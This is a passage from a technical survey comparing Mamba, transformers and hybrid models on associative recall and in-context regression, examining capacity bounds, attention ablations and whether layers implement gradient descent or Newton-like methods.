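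Their theory also gives the size that recall requires. For $N_f$ facts, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, model width $D$ and $N$ state numbers per channel, a single simplified layer succeeds with high probability when

$$ND \ \text{ is of order }\ N_f \log V ,$$

and no smaller order of memory is enough. Memory must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts but only slowly with the vocabulary. In tests with 1,024 tokens and 16 facts, the accuracy of trained models followed the predicted curve, though for the full Mamba block the fit needed an adjusted constant.

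Here width helps as much as address length, which seems to contradict the floor of 0.5, but the two tasks are scored differently. A model that retrieves tokens compares its noisy output with the vocabulary and picks the best match, so moderate noise does no harm, and a wider output makes the match more reliable. With random vectors, there is no vocabulary to match against, so all the noise counts as error. Mamba's poor score on vectors therefore overstates its difficulty with ordinary tokens.

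*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares several kinds of recurrent layer, with states of equal size, on token retrieval. With one layer and a state of 1,024 numbers, some did better than others. When the width rose from 32 to 128, all of them solved every setting. This supports the view that small states limit retrieval, but also shows that a fixed-size state does not by itself prevent it.

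Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating Park and colleagues' task with 32 or 64 state numbers per channel instead of 16, keeping the width and training the same. All 32 keys could then have perpendicular addresses. If the error fell close to the transformer's, overlap was the cause. If it stayed high, researchers could fit a decoder to the hidden state. If the decoder recovered all 32 pairs, the memory would be intact and the lookup would be at fault.

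### When the question comes first

A model that sees the question before the data can keep the one relevant item and ignore the rest, so this order should solve the problem if limited storage is the only cause. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studied this case in two Mamba-2 language models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt gives a name, then a phonebook, and the model has to return that person's ten-digit number. Earlier work had shown that Mamba falls well behind transformers even in this order.

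Putting the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. To find out why, Yarden and colleagues looked at the step size $\Delta_t$, which controls how strongly a token changes the state. They ran the model on the unmarked prompt but replaced the step sizes at the number's ten digits with those from the marked prompt. Accuracy rose to nearly the marked level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the step sizes at the correct digits by a large factor made accuracy almost perfect. The state could therefore hold the number, but the model had not written it strongly enough.

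The cause appears to be that the model identifies the relevant entry too late in its sequence of layers. A layer computes the step size from the current token's representation, so it can favour the right entry only if earlier layers have already marked it as relevant. With the word "target" in place, a probe (a small fitted map) could detect relevance after one or two layers. Without it, detection kept improving until nearly the tenth layer, and the step sizes took several more layers to reflect it. By then the model had passed some of the layers in which writing the number matters most.

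This explanation cannot apply to the experiment of Park and colleagues, where the queries come last, so every pair is relevant when Mamba reads it. But it shows that poor retrieval is weak evidence that a model's memory is full. Accuracy on marked entries also fell as the phonebooks grew, so something else must limit these models too, perhaps the gradual decay of the state.

### Two hybrid designs

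Park and colleagues responded to Mamba's retrieval problem by adding attention. Their *Standard Hybrid* is a transformer in which a Mamba block replaces the feed-forward network of each layer. *MambaFormer* adds another Mamba block at the start and omits positional encoding, since a recurrence already depends on token order.

| Four-layer model | Blocks in order |
|---|---|
| Transformer | attention, feed-forward; four times |
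| Mamba | Mamba, Mamba; four times |
| Standard Hybrid | attention, Mamba; four times |
| MambaFormer | one Mamba, then attention, Mamba; four times |
| Mamba with one attention block | three Mamba, one attention, four Mamba |

The hybrids have fewer parameters because they lack feed-forward networks. At the largest size, the transformer has 86 million and Mamba 90 million, compared with 74 million for the Standard Hybrid and 77 million for MambaFormer.

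The last model in the table replaces one of eight Mamba blocks with attention, which reduced the retrieval error at width 128 from 0.150 to 0.00006 when there were 16 queries. For the 64 tokens in the pairs, the attention block stores 16,384 numbers, half as many as the eight states of the pure Mamba model. The hybrid's total storage is about 1.4 times pure Mamba's, but its error is more than 2,000 times smaller. The improvement must therefore come mainly from keeping each token separate and attending sharply to one, rather than from the extra storage. With four queries, the same change reduced the error only twelvefold, so the model also needs enough training signal to learn to use the attention block.

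MambaFormer did better still and nearly matched the transformer with positional encoding, which kept a small lead in three of the four cases. Without positional encoding, the smaller transformer's error with four queries was over 200 times larger, yet MambaFormer has no positional encoding either. Its first Mamba block probably compensates, because the short convolution can combine each key with the value that follows it before attention matches the query to that key.

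### Where the hybrids win and where they don't

The hybrids learned decision trees and parity, and they also did well on regression with outliers. On that task, a small MambaFormer trained for 100,000 steps performed as well as other models trained with nearly five times the compute.

MambaFormer did not always match the better of Mamba and the transformer, although Park and colleagues describe it as combining the best of both architectures. On clean prompts after training with the fixed outlier, Mamba beat the transformer, but MambaFormer performed like the transformer, while the Standard Hybrid resembled Mamba. After training with orthogonal outliers, the transformer did better on clean prompts, and MambaFormer again performed like it. The extra block at the start of MambaFormer seems to change which architecture the hybrid resembles, for reasons that remain unclear.

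They also tried two artificial languages. GINC is a dataset generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states and emit tokens. RegBench generates random finite automata, and a model must infer from strings in the prompt which tokens the current automaton allows next.

| Model | GINC, 64 examples | RegBench, 15 epochs | RegBench, 120 epochs |
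|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.4% ± 0.6 | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| Mamba | 87.1% ± 7.8 | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Standard Hybrid | 85.0% ± 3.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Transformer | 84.2% ± 5.1 | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| MambaFormer | 79.6% ± 3.8 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

MambaFormer came last on GINC, but the 90% confidence intervals of all the models except the LSTM overlap, so the ranking of those four models means little. The LSTM clearly beat all four with about a third as many parameters.

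The hybrids won easily on RegBench, but their validation perplexity of 1.01 looks wrong. It would mean they predicted the next token almost with certainty. RegBench's automata choose at random among their allowed transitions, so no model should be able to do this unless nearly every state allows only one transition. The accuracy figures may still be sound, but the result needs checking.

### Retrieval in large hybrid models

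Hybrid language models now exist at much larger sizes, and researchers have tested which of their layers perform retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention heads from two RecurrentGemma models and from Jamba-Mini-1.6. One in every eight of Jamba's layers is an attention layer and the rest are Mamba layers, while RecurrentGemma uses a different recurrence. The models had to find one sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. With all attention removed, all three scored 0%, and repeating the text and the question did not help.

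Michalak and Abreu also report that about 15% of the attention heads are enough for near-perfect retrieval. Their description of the Jamba results is inconsistent. In one place accuracy is perfect down to 27 of 32 heads per layer and then declines, while in another it is still near-perfect with 5. Jamba's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, fell by six points when five heads were kept and by about 42 when all were removed. Either attention matters for much more than finding a quoted sentence, or many MMLU questions also depend on retrieval, as Michalak and Abreu suggest.

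Studies using other methods also suggest that attention is important in hybrids. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) converts a small Llama transformer into a hybrid by keeping the 20 attention heads that matter most for retrieval and replacing the other 492 with SSM heads. Removing heads one at a time then showed that 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical, but only 5 of the 492 SSM heads were. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) steered two hybrid models by intervening in their layers and found that the attention layers had more influence.

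Removing attention can only show that attention is necessary for retrieval, so it doesn't establish Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. Removing a recurrent layer can reduce retrieval just as drastically. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrids of softmax attention and linear attention, the recurrent relative of Mamba. Removing just the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less in every model, although all the softmax layers were intact.

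The recurrent layers appear to prepare the lookup that attention performs. *The Key Handoff* (2026) tests models on two-step questions, such as "Where is the ball?" after a prompt in which Alice has the ball and is in the garden. In four hybrid models, the recurrent layers carried the intermediate answer, Alice, to an attention layer, where a few heads used it to find the garden. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, copying the state of an early linear-attention layer from one prompt to another changed what the model retrieved.

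### Doing more with fewer resources

With this division of labour, a hybrid can need fewer resources than either architecture alone. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* for tasks that combine a control signal from anywhere in a long prompt with a lookup near the end. In their version of selective copying, some tokens are numbers up to $N$, and the most recent number sets how far back from the end the model must look. For the sequence p, q, 3, r, s, t, the answer is r, the third token from the end.

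The next number could refer to any of the last $N$ tokens, so an SSM has to store all of them. With $M$ possible ordinary tokens, this takes at least about $N\log M$ bits of state. If a transformer's attention only covers a window of recent tokens, its windows must add up to roughly the length of the whole prompt, because the most recent number may be anywhere in it. A two-layer hybrid needs neither the large state nor the long windows. The Mamba layer carries the most recent number forward, and the attention layer, with a window proportional to $N$, copies the token at that distance.

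Trained models showed the same advantage. Hybrids with about 2,000 parameters solved the task perfectly, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. Layer order mattered, as it did for MambaFormer on parity. A hybrid with attention before Mamba did no better than the pure models.

On a harder task, where the model must first decode the requested key from scattered binary digits, three-layer hybrids passed 50% accuracy and no pure model exceeded 40%. Cooper and colleagues also trained models of about 100 million parameters on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. The hybrid and the transformer were within two points of each other at those lengths, but the hybrid led by about ten points on longer sequences.

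Most of these comparisons handicap the transformer by giving it only windowed attention. A transformer with full attention keeps every token, so the proof shows only that it would need far more memory than the hybrid for selective copying, not that it would fail. In the one small-model test with full attention, the task was to copy the token after a marker, and the hybrid and the SSM still needed fewer parameters than the transformer. But that task requires remembering only one token, which is the kind of retrieval a fixed-size state handles best.

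## The view that Mamba refines its prediction layer by layer

Mamba comes close to least squares on linear regression, although it has no operation for inverting a matrix. Grazzi and colleagues propose that each layer improves on the previous layer's prediction, as an iterative optimizer improves an estimate step by step. Their measurements show that Mamba's predictions get better with depth, but many different procedures would produce the same pattern.

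### From one gradient step to several

The idea comes from research on transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues had shown that one linear attention layer can take one gradient step, and their construction extends to several layers because it changes the outputs in the examples instead of a separate weight vector. If a gradient step changes the weights by $\Delta w$, the layer replaces each output $y_i$ with

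$$y_i - \Delta w\cdot x_i ,$$

which is the part of the output that the step has not yet explained. The next layer can run the same computation on what is left, and the network adds up the contributions that the steps make to the query's prediction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and outputs 2 and 1, the first step gave the estimate $(1.5,\,0.5)$. This predicts 1.5 and 2, so the leftover outputs are 0.5 and $-1$. A second step on these leftovers adds

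$$\tfrac12\bigl(0.5\cdot(1,0) - 1\cdot(1,1)\bigr) = (-0.25,\,-0.5),$$

and the estimate becomes $(1.25,\,0)$.

Von Oswald and colleagues also examined the weights of trained layers, since two different algorithms can make similar predictions. They rescaled the weights of a trained one-layer model, averaged them with the weights of their hand-built construction, and found that the averaged layer had the same loss as either. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, damping each update, its loss fell just as it does under repeated gradient steps. This is good evidence that a single layer of linear attention learns to perform gradient descent.

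### Skewed inputs and GD++

The speed of gradient descent depends on how evenly the example inputs spread out. If the inputs have variance $\lambda$ along one of their principal directions and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step multiplies the estimate's error in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of these variances, the error in the leading direction grows. Below that limit, $\eta\lambda$ is close to zero in directions where the inputs hardly vary, so the estimate barely improves there.

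Gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps to bring the error down to $\epsilon$, where $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number. For perfectly even inputs, $\kappa$ is 1. For the skewed inputs of Grazzi and colleagues, it is 400 when the variances fall as $1/i^2$ and 160,000 when they fall as $1/i^4$.

A preconditioned method speeds this up by making the directions more even. Von Oswald and colleagues use a simple version that they call GD++. Along with each gradient step, it transforms every input, including the query, by

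$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_i ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. If $XX^{\top}$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ in some direction, the transformation changes it to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues proportionally more than small ones. With $\gamma = 1/3$, for instance, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.25 become 0.44 and 0.21, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1.

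Trained transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but GD++ described them well. In a model that applied one layer twice, a single step size and a single $\gamma$ were enough, and averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked. For a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The evidence from the weights therefore covers only the shallowest models, while the regression experiments used 12-layer transformers and 24-block Mambas.

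### The probe of Grazzi and colleagues

To find out whether Mamba also improves its prediction from layer to layer, Grazzi and colleagues probed the models they had trained on skewed linear regression, sparse linear regression, ReLU networks and decision trees. For each task, such as one particular weight vector $w$, the procedure had four steps:

1. Take a fixed list of examples and run the model on it 50 times, each time with a different query at the end.
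2. After every layer $l$, take the vector $z_l$ at the query's position and apply the model's own output decoder $g$, which normally reads only the last layer.
3. Using 10 of the queries, choose a scale $a_l$ and a shift $b_l$ by least squares, so that $a_l\,g(z_l)+b_l$ comes as close as possible to the true outputs.
4. Measure the squared error of these adjusted predictions on the other 40 queries.

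They repeated this for 128 tasks and averaged the errors.

The scale and shift are necessary because the decoder was trained on the last layer's output, and earlier layers may express the same prediction in different units. Limiting the probe to these two numbers keeps it from solving the task on its own. The vector $z_l$ has 256 entries and probably still contains the 20 coordinates of the query, so a probe with a free weight for every entry could run its own regression. With 20 queries to fit, it could find $w$ exactly, even if the layer had computed nothing from the examples. With only a scale and a shift, if the decoder's output at some layer is unrelated to the answer, the adjusted prediction is about a quarter worse than a constant guess, because ten points are too few to set the scale to exactly zero.

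The restriction also means that the probe can detect a prediction only if it lies along the one direction that the decoder reads. If a layer computed a good estimate of $w$ but stored it elsewhere in the vector, the probe's error would still be large. The probe's curves therefore show when the answer becomes readable along that direction, which may be later than when the model has the information to compute it.

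### The curves

Grazzi and colleagues' Mamba has 24 blocks and their transformer has 12 layers, so they plot the error against the fraction of the network the prompt has passed through. The curves for the two architectures have similar shapes.

| Function class | Examples in the prompt | Error from the first layer to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed linear | 40 | logarithm of the error falls almost in a straight line |
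| Sparse linear | 40 | logarithm of the error falls almost in a straight line |
| ReLU networks | 100 | falls somewhat gradually after some layers |
| Decision trees | 100 | stays high for more than half of the layers |

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each layer removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. For linear functions and ReLU networks, the fitted scale was close to 1 and the shift close to 0 after the first layers, so the decoder's intermediate predictions needed little adjustment. The fitted values varied between tasks in the early layers but hardly at all near the output.

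The trees fit the proposal less well. If the model were an optimizer taking similar steps throughout, the error should start to fall early, as it does for linear functions. The first half of the network may identify which coordinates matter, and the later layers may then use this to find the right value. Or it may be impossible to approximate an answer that depends on four tests in a row until most of the computation is done. In either case, the model would be computing in stages, with each layer preparing something for the next without improving the prediction.

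### Gradient descent or something faster

For skewed regression, Grazzi and colleagues also ran 24 steps of gradient descent and of GD++, one for each Mamba block. Mamba and the transformer both ended with lower errors than either method. Gradient descent converged more slowly than GD++, which the researchers attribute to the skewed inputs.

Both baselines are weaker than they need to be. For gradient descent, Grazzi and colleagues used the step size $2/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min})$, computed separately for each task. This step size is theoretically optimal for the worst direction, but poor for predicting outputs after only a few steps. In the leading direction, the estimate overshoots the right value and lands almost as far on the other side, so the error there shrinks as slowly as in the direction with the least variance. This hurts predictions because the leading direction accounts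 for most of the variance in the outputs. A step about half as large would remove nearly all the error in that direction at once.

The GD++ baseline used a single $\gamma$ of about 0.0002, tuned for all tasks and steps. With 40 examples and a leading variance of 1, the transformation shrinks the leading direction by less than 1% per step. Mamba's lower error than this baseline does not show that it does better than the version of GD++ that matched the five-layer transformers, which had a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer.

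Methods of another kind converge much faster than gradient descent. Least squares needs the inverse of $S = X^{\top}X$, where the example inputs are now the rows of $X$, and iterative Newton computes it without ever inverting a matrix. It starts from a small multiple of $S$ and repeats

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k X^{\top} y .$$

This is fast because each iteration squares the relative error. If $S$ is just the number 4, whose inverse is 0.25, and $M_0 = 0.1$, the next values are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. The relative error falls from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Gradient descent with a comparable step would multiply the error by 0.6 each time, so it would need 16 steps to get as far as Newton does in four. In general, iterative Newton needs about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations, so skewed inputs hardly slow it down.

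The next table gives the share of the initial prediction error that remains after a given number of steps. The figures are calculations for example inputs with variances of exactly $1, 1/4, 1/9, \ldots, 1/400$, with Newton's method starting from $M_0=S$, where $S$ is the covariance.

| Method | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size of Grazzi and colleagues | 67% | 61% | 52% |
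| Gradient descent, about half that step size | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Iterative Newton | 14% | 3% | practically 0 |

Halving the step size makes the baseline about ten times more accurate. The covariance of 40 random inputs is more uneven than this idealized one, which makes the original step size even worse. Even with the smaller step size, 5% of the error remains after 24 steps, while both trained models closely match least squares at 40 examples. Each Mamba block is therefore unlikely to take one plain gradient step of a fixed size. Gradient descent with a step size learned for each layer would reduce the error faster, and the results don't rule it out.

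The shape of the curves does not identify the method either. On a logarithmic scale, the error of gradient descent flattens out with more steps, because the remaining error lies in directions where it converges slowly. The error of Newton's method falls more and more steeply. Grazzi and colleagues measured almost straight lines, which lie between the two. A block might also do more or less than one step of whatever method it follows, which would change the shape.

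### Evidence that transformers resemble Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared a transformer's layers with specific algorithms, which the probe of Grazzi and colleagues does not do. They used the training setup of Garg and colleagues and fitted one new output map per layer on all prompts together, so the map could not adapt to a particular $w$ either.

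They then used two measures of similarity. One is the cosine similarity between the model's errors along a prompt and an algorithm's errors on the same prompt. The other compares the algorithm's estimated weight vector with the one induced by the model's predictions. To recover this induced weight vector, they kept the examples fixed, collected the model's predictions for many more queries than there are dimensions, and fit a linear function to those predictions. For each layer, they looked for the number of iterations at which the algorithm was most similar to that layer.

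From layer 3 to layer 9, each transformer layer corresponded to roughly three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues also trained the transformer on skewed inputs with a condition number of 100, where the directions of the skew changed from prompt to prompt. Its final accuracy still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same as with unskewed inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

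These results make it very unlikely that transformers with softmax attention use plain gradient descent, but they do not show that the transformers use Newton's method in particular. BFGS, which also uses curvature information, showed the same linear match with depth, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. This makes it rather hard to distinguish an elaborate form of GD++ from a Newton-like method.

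Their proof that transformers can run Newton's method also does not explain the trained model. The construction needs $k+8$ layers for $k$ iterations, so 12 layers would run only four, but the trained model matches about 21. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention alone can carry out one Newton step for matrix inversion in two layers, which would still give only six steps in 12 layers. The trained transformer must be using a more efficient method than either construction, or a different method whose error is similar to that of Newton's method.

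Neither construction applies directly to Mamba. Both multiply matrices that depend on all the examples, and a Mamba block would have to do this through its recurrence and its gate. That doesn't seem impossible, since a linear recurrence can accumulate sums of products much as linear attention does. But a block processes the examples in order, so its output for an early example can't depend on later ones. Causal attention has the same restriction, which Fu and colleagues avoid in their proof by letting every token attend to the whole prompt.

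### Recurrent models that don't refine

Fu and colleagues repeated their analysis with an LSTM, an older recurrent network, which had 10 layers and 5.3 million parameters. Its predictions did not improve with depth at all. An output map fitted to the first layer was as accurate as the full network, although the final error was much larger than the transformer's. The errors of the two models resembled those of different algorithms:

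| Algorithm | Similarity to the transformer's errors | Similarity to the LSTM's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Newton | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

Online gradient descent processes one example at a time, so it tends to fit recent examples better than early ones. The LSTM had the same bias. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model with limited memory has to learn in a roughly online way.

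The LSTM result shows that a deep recurrent network need not improve its prediction from layer to layer, which makes the finding of Grazzi and colleagues more informative. Mamba does improve its prediction this way, even though its memory is also a fixed-size state, so on this measure it resembles the transformer more than the LSTM. The table also shows that a high similarity score is not enough to establish which method a model uses. The transformer's similarity to gradient descent is 0.957, but the convergence rates are strong evidence that it uses a different method.

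Residual connections, which transformers and Mamba have but stacked LSTMs ordinarily lack, may account for part of the difference. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the decoder reads at the end. Apart from a normalization, the final prediction is a sum with one contribution from each layer, so partial sums could plausibly get closer to the answer as more terms are added.

### Refinement that follows no optimizer

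Predictions commonly improve from layer to layer even in networks that have no regression problem to solve. Fu and colleagues point out that this happens in transformer language models. The improvement there need not come from minimizing a loss on examples in the prompt. One would therefore expect a falling error curve from almost any residual network that spreads its computation across its layers.

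Training can also produce refinement directly. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a transformer that applies a single layer 20 times, adding the prompt back in at each pass. The loss covered the output of each of the last 15 passes, so training rewarded good predictions well before the final one. The model matched an ordinary 12-layer transformer on linear regression while using a twelfth of the parameters.

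Yang and colleagues then trained a small two-layer network to decode two quantities from each layer or pass: the vector $X^{\top}y$, which gives the first gradient step, and the least-squares weights. In the looped model, both became easier to decode with every pass. In the ordinary transformer, they were easiest to decode around layer 10 of 12. So a standard model's estimate of $w$ can be easiest to decode before the last layers, which may turn that estimate into a prediction for the query. Grazzi and colleagues' probe tracks only the prediction, so it would not show whether the model had estimated $w$ in earlier layers.

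A steadily improving answer also doesn't show that a model has learned a general algorithm. When Yang and colleagues made the test inputs three times as large as those in training, the looped transformer did worse than the ordinary one. They conclude that the looped transformer had learned to imitate an iterative method only on inputs like those in its training data.

### Errors that fall and then rise

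Grazzi and colleagues also ran their probe on skewed regression with up to 160 examples, four times as many as in training, where Mamba's final prediction is known to get worse. For both architectures, the error at every layer was lowest, or close to it, with 40 examples. With 160 examples, Mamba's error fell to a good value in the middle of the network and then rose again towards the output.

The U-shape does not by itself refute the iterative view, because an optimizer can diverge. If each block summed the gradient over all examples without dividing by their number, its step would be four times as large with 160 examples as with 40. If the step size were tuned so that $\eta\lambda = 1$ in the leading direction at 40 examples, the effective value at 160 would be 4, and each step would multiply the error in that direction by $1-4=-3$. The total error should then grow from the first block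 on, because most of it lies in that direction. But on long prompts Mamba's early blocks evidently still reduce the error and its later ones increase it, so the blocks can't all be applying the same rule with the same step size.

One possible reason, suggested by the unexplored states hypothesis of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, is that the later blocks receive inputs outside their training range, perhaps because small deviations in the early blocks add up. A simple experiment would be to switch off the last blocks one at a time on prompts of 160 examples. If the prediction recovered, those blocks' own contributions would be causing the problem. If it didn't, the early blocks' output would already contain an error that the probe cannot detect.

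### What a stronger test would measure

Grazzi and colleagues are mostly cautious about the mechanism. They call their insights preliminary and acknowledge that a linear probe may oversimplify what the model does. They also tested only a few model sizes and configurations. In their results section, however, they describe the curves for linear regression as strong evidence that both architectures use an iterative scheme. That description is fair if "iterative" only means that the prediction improves in stages, but too strong if it means that Mamba runs an optimization algorithm on the examples.

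The most obvious improvement would be to recover Mamba's induced weight vector after every block, as Fu and colleagues did for the transformer. Grazzi and colleagues already ran each task with 50 queries, more than the 20 that a linear function requires. Skewed inputs would make the comparison especially clear, because the algorithms differ in the order and speed with which they learn each direction. Under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the error in each direction shrinks by a constant factor that depends on the variance in that direction. Newton's method squares the relative error at each iteration, so after several iterations of little progress in a direction, it learns that direction within two or three more.

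Intervening on the blocks would be a stronger test than comparing weight vectors, since even matching vectors would only describe each block's results. Von Oswald and colleagues repeated a trained layer and found that it continued to act like a gradient step. With Mamba, one could repeat a middle block or swap two neighbouring ones. If the blocks perform steps of the same method, the prediction should stay accurate after the swap and might improve with the repetition, whereas either change should ruin it if each block performs a different stage of one computation.

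Such tests do not seem to exist yet for Mamba on regression. In the main later study of how Mamba learns linear functions in context, Jiang and colleagues analyse a single layer, so their results cannot show whether predictions improve from layer to layer.

### Similar performance with different internals

Mamba and the transformer might compute their answers differently even if their error curves were identical. Research on language models provides an example. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (*Findings of ACL 2026*, July 2026) compares transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

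The comparison relies on function vectors. When a prompt contains examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, some parts of the model produce an output that depends on the task but hardly on the particular examples. In a transformer, these parts are attention heads, the units that each layer runs in parallel. A head's function vector is its average output at the last token of many prompts for the same task. To find the heads that carry information about the task, the researchers gave the model prompts with shuffled, useless examples and replaced one head's output with its function vector. If the correct answer then became more likely, the head evidently supplied such information.

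The researchers tested the selected heads with two interventions. In the steering experiment, they added the function vectors to prompts with no examples to see whether the model would still perform the task. In the ablation experiment, they replaced the heads' outputs with an average over all tasks, which removes the information about the current task.

The models behaved broadly alike. On 17 datasets that test recalled facts and simple word changes, all learned from the examples. On 16 datasets that require understanding a text, such as detecting hate speech, Mamba-2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained little from correct examples. But when the researchers consistently swapped the labels, so that the models could not rely on what they already knew, all the models learned the new labels from the prompt.

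The models differed internally. Steering considerably improved the transformers and Mamba on the recall tasks but had little effect on Mamba-2, although ablation affected Mamba-2 about as much as the others. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* concludes that Mamba-2's heads matter for something other than representing the task, and speculates that the model learns from examples by another mechanism. Function vectors had less effect on the text-understanding tasks in every architecture, so the mechanism seems to depend on both the task and the model.

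The contrast between Mamba and Mamba-2 may be partly an artefact of how the researchers defined a head. Mamba's layers are not divided into heads, so the researchers treated each layer as a single head. Replacing a head therefore changes the whole output of a layer's recurrence in Mamba, but only part of it in Mamba-2. A larger intervention should have a larger effect even if both models store the task in the same way. The models also had different training data, which the researchers could not control.

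Function vectors also represent tasks that the model mostly knows from training and only has to recognize. In regression, the prompt has to supply 20 new numbers, and an average over prompts with different weight vectors could not contain them. The closest equivalent would be a vector that encodes the estimate of $w$ for a single list of examples. Researchers could take that vector from a middle block of Mamba, insert it into a run with a different list, and check whether the prediction for the query follows the first list's function or the second's. Repeating this at every block, in a Mamba and a transformer trained on the same prompts, would show where each model stores its estimate and whether later layers keep changing it.

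## The view that Mamba learns example by example in its recurrent state

A recurrent layer reads the examples one at a time, so it could keep an estimate of $w$ in its hidden state, improve it after each example instead of from layer to layer, and apply it to the query at the end. Jiang and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer Mamba learns such an update. But the update lacks the error correction of true online gradient descent, and the model's predictions on linear regression almost exactly match those of linear attention.

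### The online step and its average

Online gradient descent takes one gradient step per example, in the order read. The squared error on one example is $\frac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, and its gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. With learning rate $\eta$, the step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(w\cdot x-y)\,x = (I-\eta\,xx^{\top})\,w+\eta\,y\,x .$$

The first form shows that the estimate moves in proportion to its prediction error. The second form is linear in $w$ and looks much like an SSM recurrence, which multiplies the old state by a factor and adds a new term.

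Mamba's diagonal gate cannot multiply the hidden state by $I-\eta\,xx^{\top}$. The entry of $xx^{\top}$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is $x_a x_b$, so the new value of $w_1$ depends on the old values of $w_2$, $w_3$ and all the others. But Mamba's matrix $A$ is diagonal, so each number in the hidden state decays independently of the others.

It can multiply the state by the average of that matrix. If the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, then $xx^{\top}$ averages to the identity and the step becomes

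$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,w+\eta\,y\,x .$$

This is the simplest Mamba recurrence, with $yx$ as the new content and $\eta$ as the fraction of the state that it replaces.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference. The true weights are $(2,-1)$, the inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the outputs are 2 and 1. With $\eta=\frac12$ and a start at zero, the estimates are:

| Rule | After the first example | After the second example |
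|---|---|---|
| True online step | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Averaged step | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0.5)$ |

The estimate $(1,0)$ correctly predicts 1 for the second input, so the true step leaves it unchanged. The averaged step makes no prediction, so it halves the old estimate to $(0.5,0)$ and adds $\frac12(1,1)$ even though the estimate already fits this input. For the query $(0,1)$, where the right answer is $-1$, the prediction is 0 after the true step and 0.5 after the averaged step.

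The averaged step is also online gradient descent, but on a different loss, $\frac12\lVert w-yx\rVert^2$. It tracks a running mean of $yx$, which equals $w$ on average when the inputs are isotropic. A prompt that repeats one pair many times would distinguish the two rules. If $\eta$ is small enough, the true step settles on an estimate that predicts $y$ for that input. The averaged step settles on $yx$, which predicts $y\lVert x\rVert^2$, about 20 times too large in 20 dimensions.

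### What Jiang and colleagues trained

Their model is a single layer of Mamba's recurrence, without the convolution, the multiplicative branch or any feed-forward network. Each token holds an input and its output, $(x_i,y_i)$, and the query token holds $(x_q,0)$. The prediction is the $y$ coordinate of the layer's final output.

Training adjusts only $W_B$, $W_C$ and their biases, which are used to compute $B_t$ and $C_t$. Jiang and colleagues fixed $A=-I$ and set the step size to $(\ln 2)/N$ for every token, where $N$ is the number of examples. The layer therefore multiplies the old state by $\alpha=2^{-1/N}$ at each token, so the first example retains about half of its initial weight by the end of the examples. The fixed step size removes the input-dependent forgetting that lets Mamba skip a token, leaving selection only in what the layer writes to the state and reads from it.

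Write $\tilde h_l$ for the estimate of $w$ after $l$ examples, which is the hidden state of the output coordinate as seen through the trained $W_C$. Gradient descent on the expected loss, from random initial weights, converges to a layer with the update

$$\tilde h_l=\alpha\,\tilde h_{l-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,y_l x_l,\qquad \beta=\frac{2(1+\alpha)}{\alpha\,\bigl(3(1-\alpha)d+4-2\alpha\bigr)} .$$

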